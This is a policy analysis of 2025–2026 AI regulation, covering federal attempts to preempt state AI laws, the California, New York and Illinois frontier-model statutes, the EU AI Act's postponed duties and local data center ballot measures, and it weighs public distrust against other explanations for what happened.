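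Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump supported the attempt, but the leaders removed the language in December, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

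On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Federal law overrides state law only when Congress passes a statute or an agency makes a rule under powers Congress gave it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has made this argument against every federal attempt to override state AI laws since the December order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The threat of a lawsuit or lost funding may still discourage legislators from passing new laws, but this effect is hard to measure because it includes bills that were never introduced.

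In 2026 the White House offered Congress a narrower plan. It would preempt state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI, but would let states enforce general laws that protect children and consumers. States would also keep control over where companies can build data centers. These exceptions address some of the main objections from 2025.

In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. In exchange, new federal rules would require companies to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to outside audits. The act would also establish CAISI in statute for the first time and make it a regulator with $100 million a year and the power to license auditors.

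The draft's reach is disputed. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) says the draft would override a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on marking AI-generated images. Charlie Bullock called the draft the best federal plan so far but argued that Congress should not pass it as written, because courts would probably read the preemption clause more broadly than its sponsors might intend. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

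### The laws that states kept

While these attempts failed, three states passed laws on the most advanced AI models. State legislatures could repeal these laws, courts could strike them down, and Congress could preempt them.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns and sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. Meta, Google and OpenAI had all opposed SB 1047.

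New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, days after Trump's order against state AI laws. The legislature had passed a version that would have banned companies from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, made the law more like California's and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

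Illinois went further in one respect by requiring independent audits. Charlie Bullock warns that the state may not be able to make them rigorous. Companies will choose and pay the auditors, the standards are vague, and the law gives no agency explicit power to write more detailed rules.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and modest ones that resembled the industry's existing practices became law. The survival of these laws is weaker evidence that they will last than it appears, because a company that already publishes a safety plan has little reason to spend money fighting a law that requires one. xAI has met California's requirement with a short, general plan, and the state has no realistic way to demand more.

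State laws can also weaken without action by Congress. Colorado passed a broader law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, but its legislature delayed its start from February to June 2026 after businesses objected. The law also led to a court fight, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

### Congress since the midterms

Congress has passed little AI legislation to replace state laws. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them, but it places no duties on the companies that develop AI models. The House passed it by 409 to 2, which shows that even while public trust is low, Congress can act on AI when the harm is obvious and few interest groups object.

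Broader bills have moved slowly. Congress had dozens of AI bills across both chambers by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had passed a committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of the 11 would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI.

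By early December, the outgoing Congress had not passed a federal standard for advanced AI. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, but the new Congress doesn't meet until January. Londono notes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that members of the new Congress want stricter rules but would have to get them past a president who favors light ones. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 67 votes in the Senate, so a strict law would need many Republican votes.

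The election makes it unlikely that Congress will preempt state laws without replacing them. A trade like the one in the June draft remains possible, because AI companies want a single national standard and many Democrats want federal rules.

### Whether distrust protected the state laws

Supporters of state AI laws could argue that low trust in the federal government has helped them. Preemption would replace state protections with federal ones, and most voters doubt the federal government. In the 2025 poll for Common Sense Media, far more voters trusted state and local leaders on AI than trusted federal leaders. Members of Congress who supported preemption would therefore have had to defend an unpopular change.

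Some of the record fits this argument. Congress rejected preemption in July 2025 and left it out of the defense bill that December, although the president wanted it. Senator Blackburn, whose decision helped defeat the ban, told the Senate that Congress had shown it could not legislate on emerging technology. Her statement is the most direct one linking a preemption vote to doubts about federal competence.

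But voters' distrust of the government explains the deciding votes in July 2025 less well. The budget bill needed only a simple majority, so the ban failed for lack of Republican support. By then, Republican voters had come to trust the government on AI more than Democratic voters did. If distrust had been the main obstacle, Republican senators should have been under less pressure than Democrats. Republicans had other reasons to object, including a belief in states' authority and concern for children and musicians. The 17 governors were also defending their own powers.

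The defense bill differed because it needed 60 votes in the Senate, and therefore some from Democrats. Democratic voters distrusted the federal government on AI, but Democratic senators also wanted stricter AI rules than Republican leaders were offering, so they would have had reason to oppose preemption even under a trusted president.

Reactions to the June draft help show whether people oppose preemption because they distrust Washington or mainly because they fear having no rules. Those who distrust Washington should oppose it even when it comes with federal rules, while the others should accept a fair exchange. Charlie Bullock predicts that most AI safety advocates would support the draft or stay neutral if it clearly replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk with equivalent federal ones. Trahan supported preemption once it came with federal safeguards. At least among these specialists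 and legislators, the main objection was to losing protection, regardless of which level of government provided it.

Distrust probably helped to make preemption unpopular and gave its opponents a persuasive argument, but the record doesn't show that preemption would have passed without that distrust. Congress still prepared another attempt each time one failed.

### Postponement in Europe and votes on data centers

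The European Union's experience suggests that a trusted regulator and a statute may not be enough. The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its duties for high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, were due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices to August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

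In Pew's 2025 survey, people in the median country trusted the EU to regulate AI more than they trusted the United States. The EU still postponed some of its main AI rules before they took effect. The European Commission's reasons included unfinished technical standards, and companies, for which the rules were expensive, had lobbied for more time. The same amendment added a ban on apps that create fake nude images, a harm that anyone could recognize. The ban began to apply in December.

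On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). The president had strongly supported more data centers, and the industry had far more money than its local opponents.

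In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 56% of registered voters supported limits on building data centers. Among Republicans, the share was 43%, according to 商傳媒. Opponents of data centers mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so the ballots were not votes on the safety of AI models.

The ballot measures show that AI's low priority in national politics does not necessarily protect the industry. In a congressional election, voters who dislike data centers also have to consider prices, immigration and other issues. A ballot measure lets them vote on data centers alone, and lets people who distrust officials make the decision themselves. Voters have no equivalent way to decide on testing advanced models, because federal law has no national referendum and few voters could judge the technical details.

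### Trust and the other explanations

The table lists the main safeguards and the cause of each outcome that has the most direct evidence behind it. The causes often overlap.

| Safeguard | Legal form | Position in early December 2026 | Best-supported cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's reporting rules | Executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | Change of party |
| AI Safety Institute | Office within the Commerce Department | Still open, with a new name and task | Change of party |
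| Early government access to models | Executive order | Voluntary, for up to 30 days instead of 90 | Pressure from technology figures |
| Restriction on Fable 5 | Export control | A newer version is public | Fear of cyberattacks led to the restriction |
| September 2026 agreement | Voluntary commitment | Auditors due by December 31 | Public fears before the midterms |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | State statutes | In place, though New York's has not taken effect | Congress did not agree on preemption |
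| EU high-risk duties | EU statute | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Late standards and industry pressure |
| Local limits on data centers | Ballot measures | Voters opposed data centers in nearly every case | Local costs |

The change of party in the White House explains the end of Biden's order, but it can't explain the changes to the May 2026 draft or why the administration first dismissed safety concerns and then removed a model from public use, since the same president was in office throughout.

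Industry lobbying is the best-supported explanation for why the signing of the May draft stopped, since Lennett names the people who intervened the day before. Campaign money may have a slower effect. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to spend millions of dollars opposing the congressional campaign of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Other legislators could take that as a warning. But the industry lost the preemption votes and nearly all the data center ballots, so its influence seems greatest when a few officials decide privately.

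Competition with China appears in almost every argument for light rules. It is hard to tell whether competition is the real reason or a justification for a decision officials would have made anyway. Rivalry with foreign powers has also led to restrictions, including export controls on advanced chips, so it doesn't always favor companies.

Low public attention gives politicians room to change AI safeguards. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) observes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the midterm campaigns. Trump could shorten a testing period from 90 to 30 days with little fear of losing votes, because few people knew about either figure.

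A safeguard's legal form affects how quickly it can be removed and who has to agree. President Trump alone ended Biden's order in a day, while two attempts to override state statutes failed in Congress despite his support. But legislators can delay a statute before it takes effect, as they did with the European and Colorado laws, and the testing institute continued after the order that had guided it ended.

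Low trust is the explanation with the least direct evidence. No official justified weakening an AI safeguard by saying that the public doubted the government's ability to run it. But officials would rarely say so, and distrust could have had its effect earlier, by discouraging legislators from proposing a strong federal regulator. The clearest recorded example is Blackburn's argument, in which doubt about Congress helped keep state safeguards in force.
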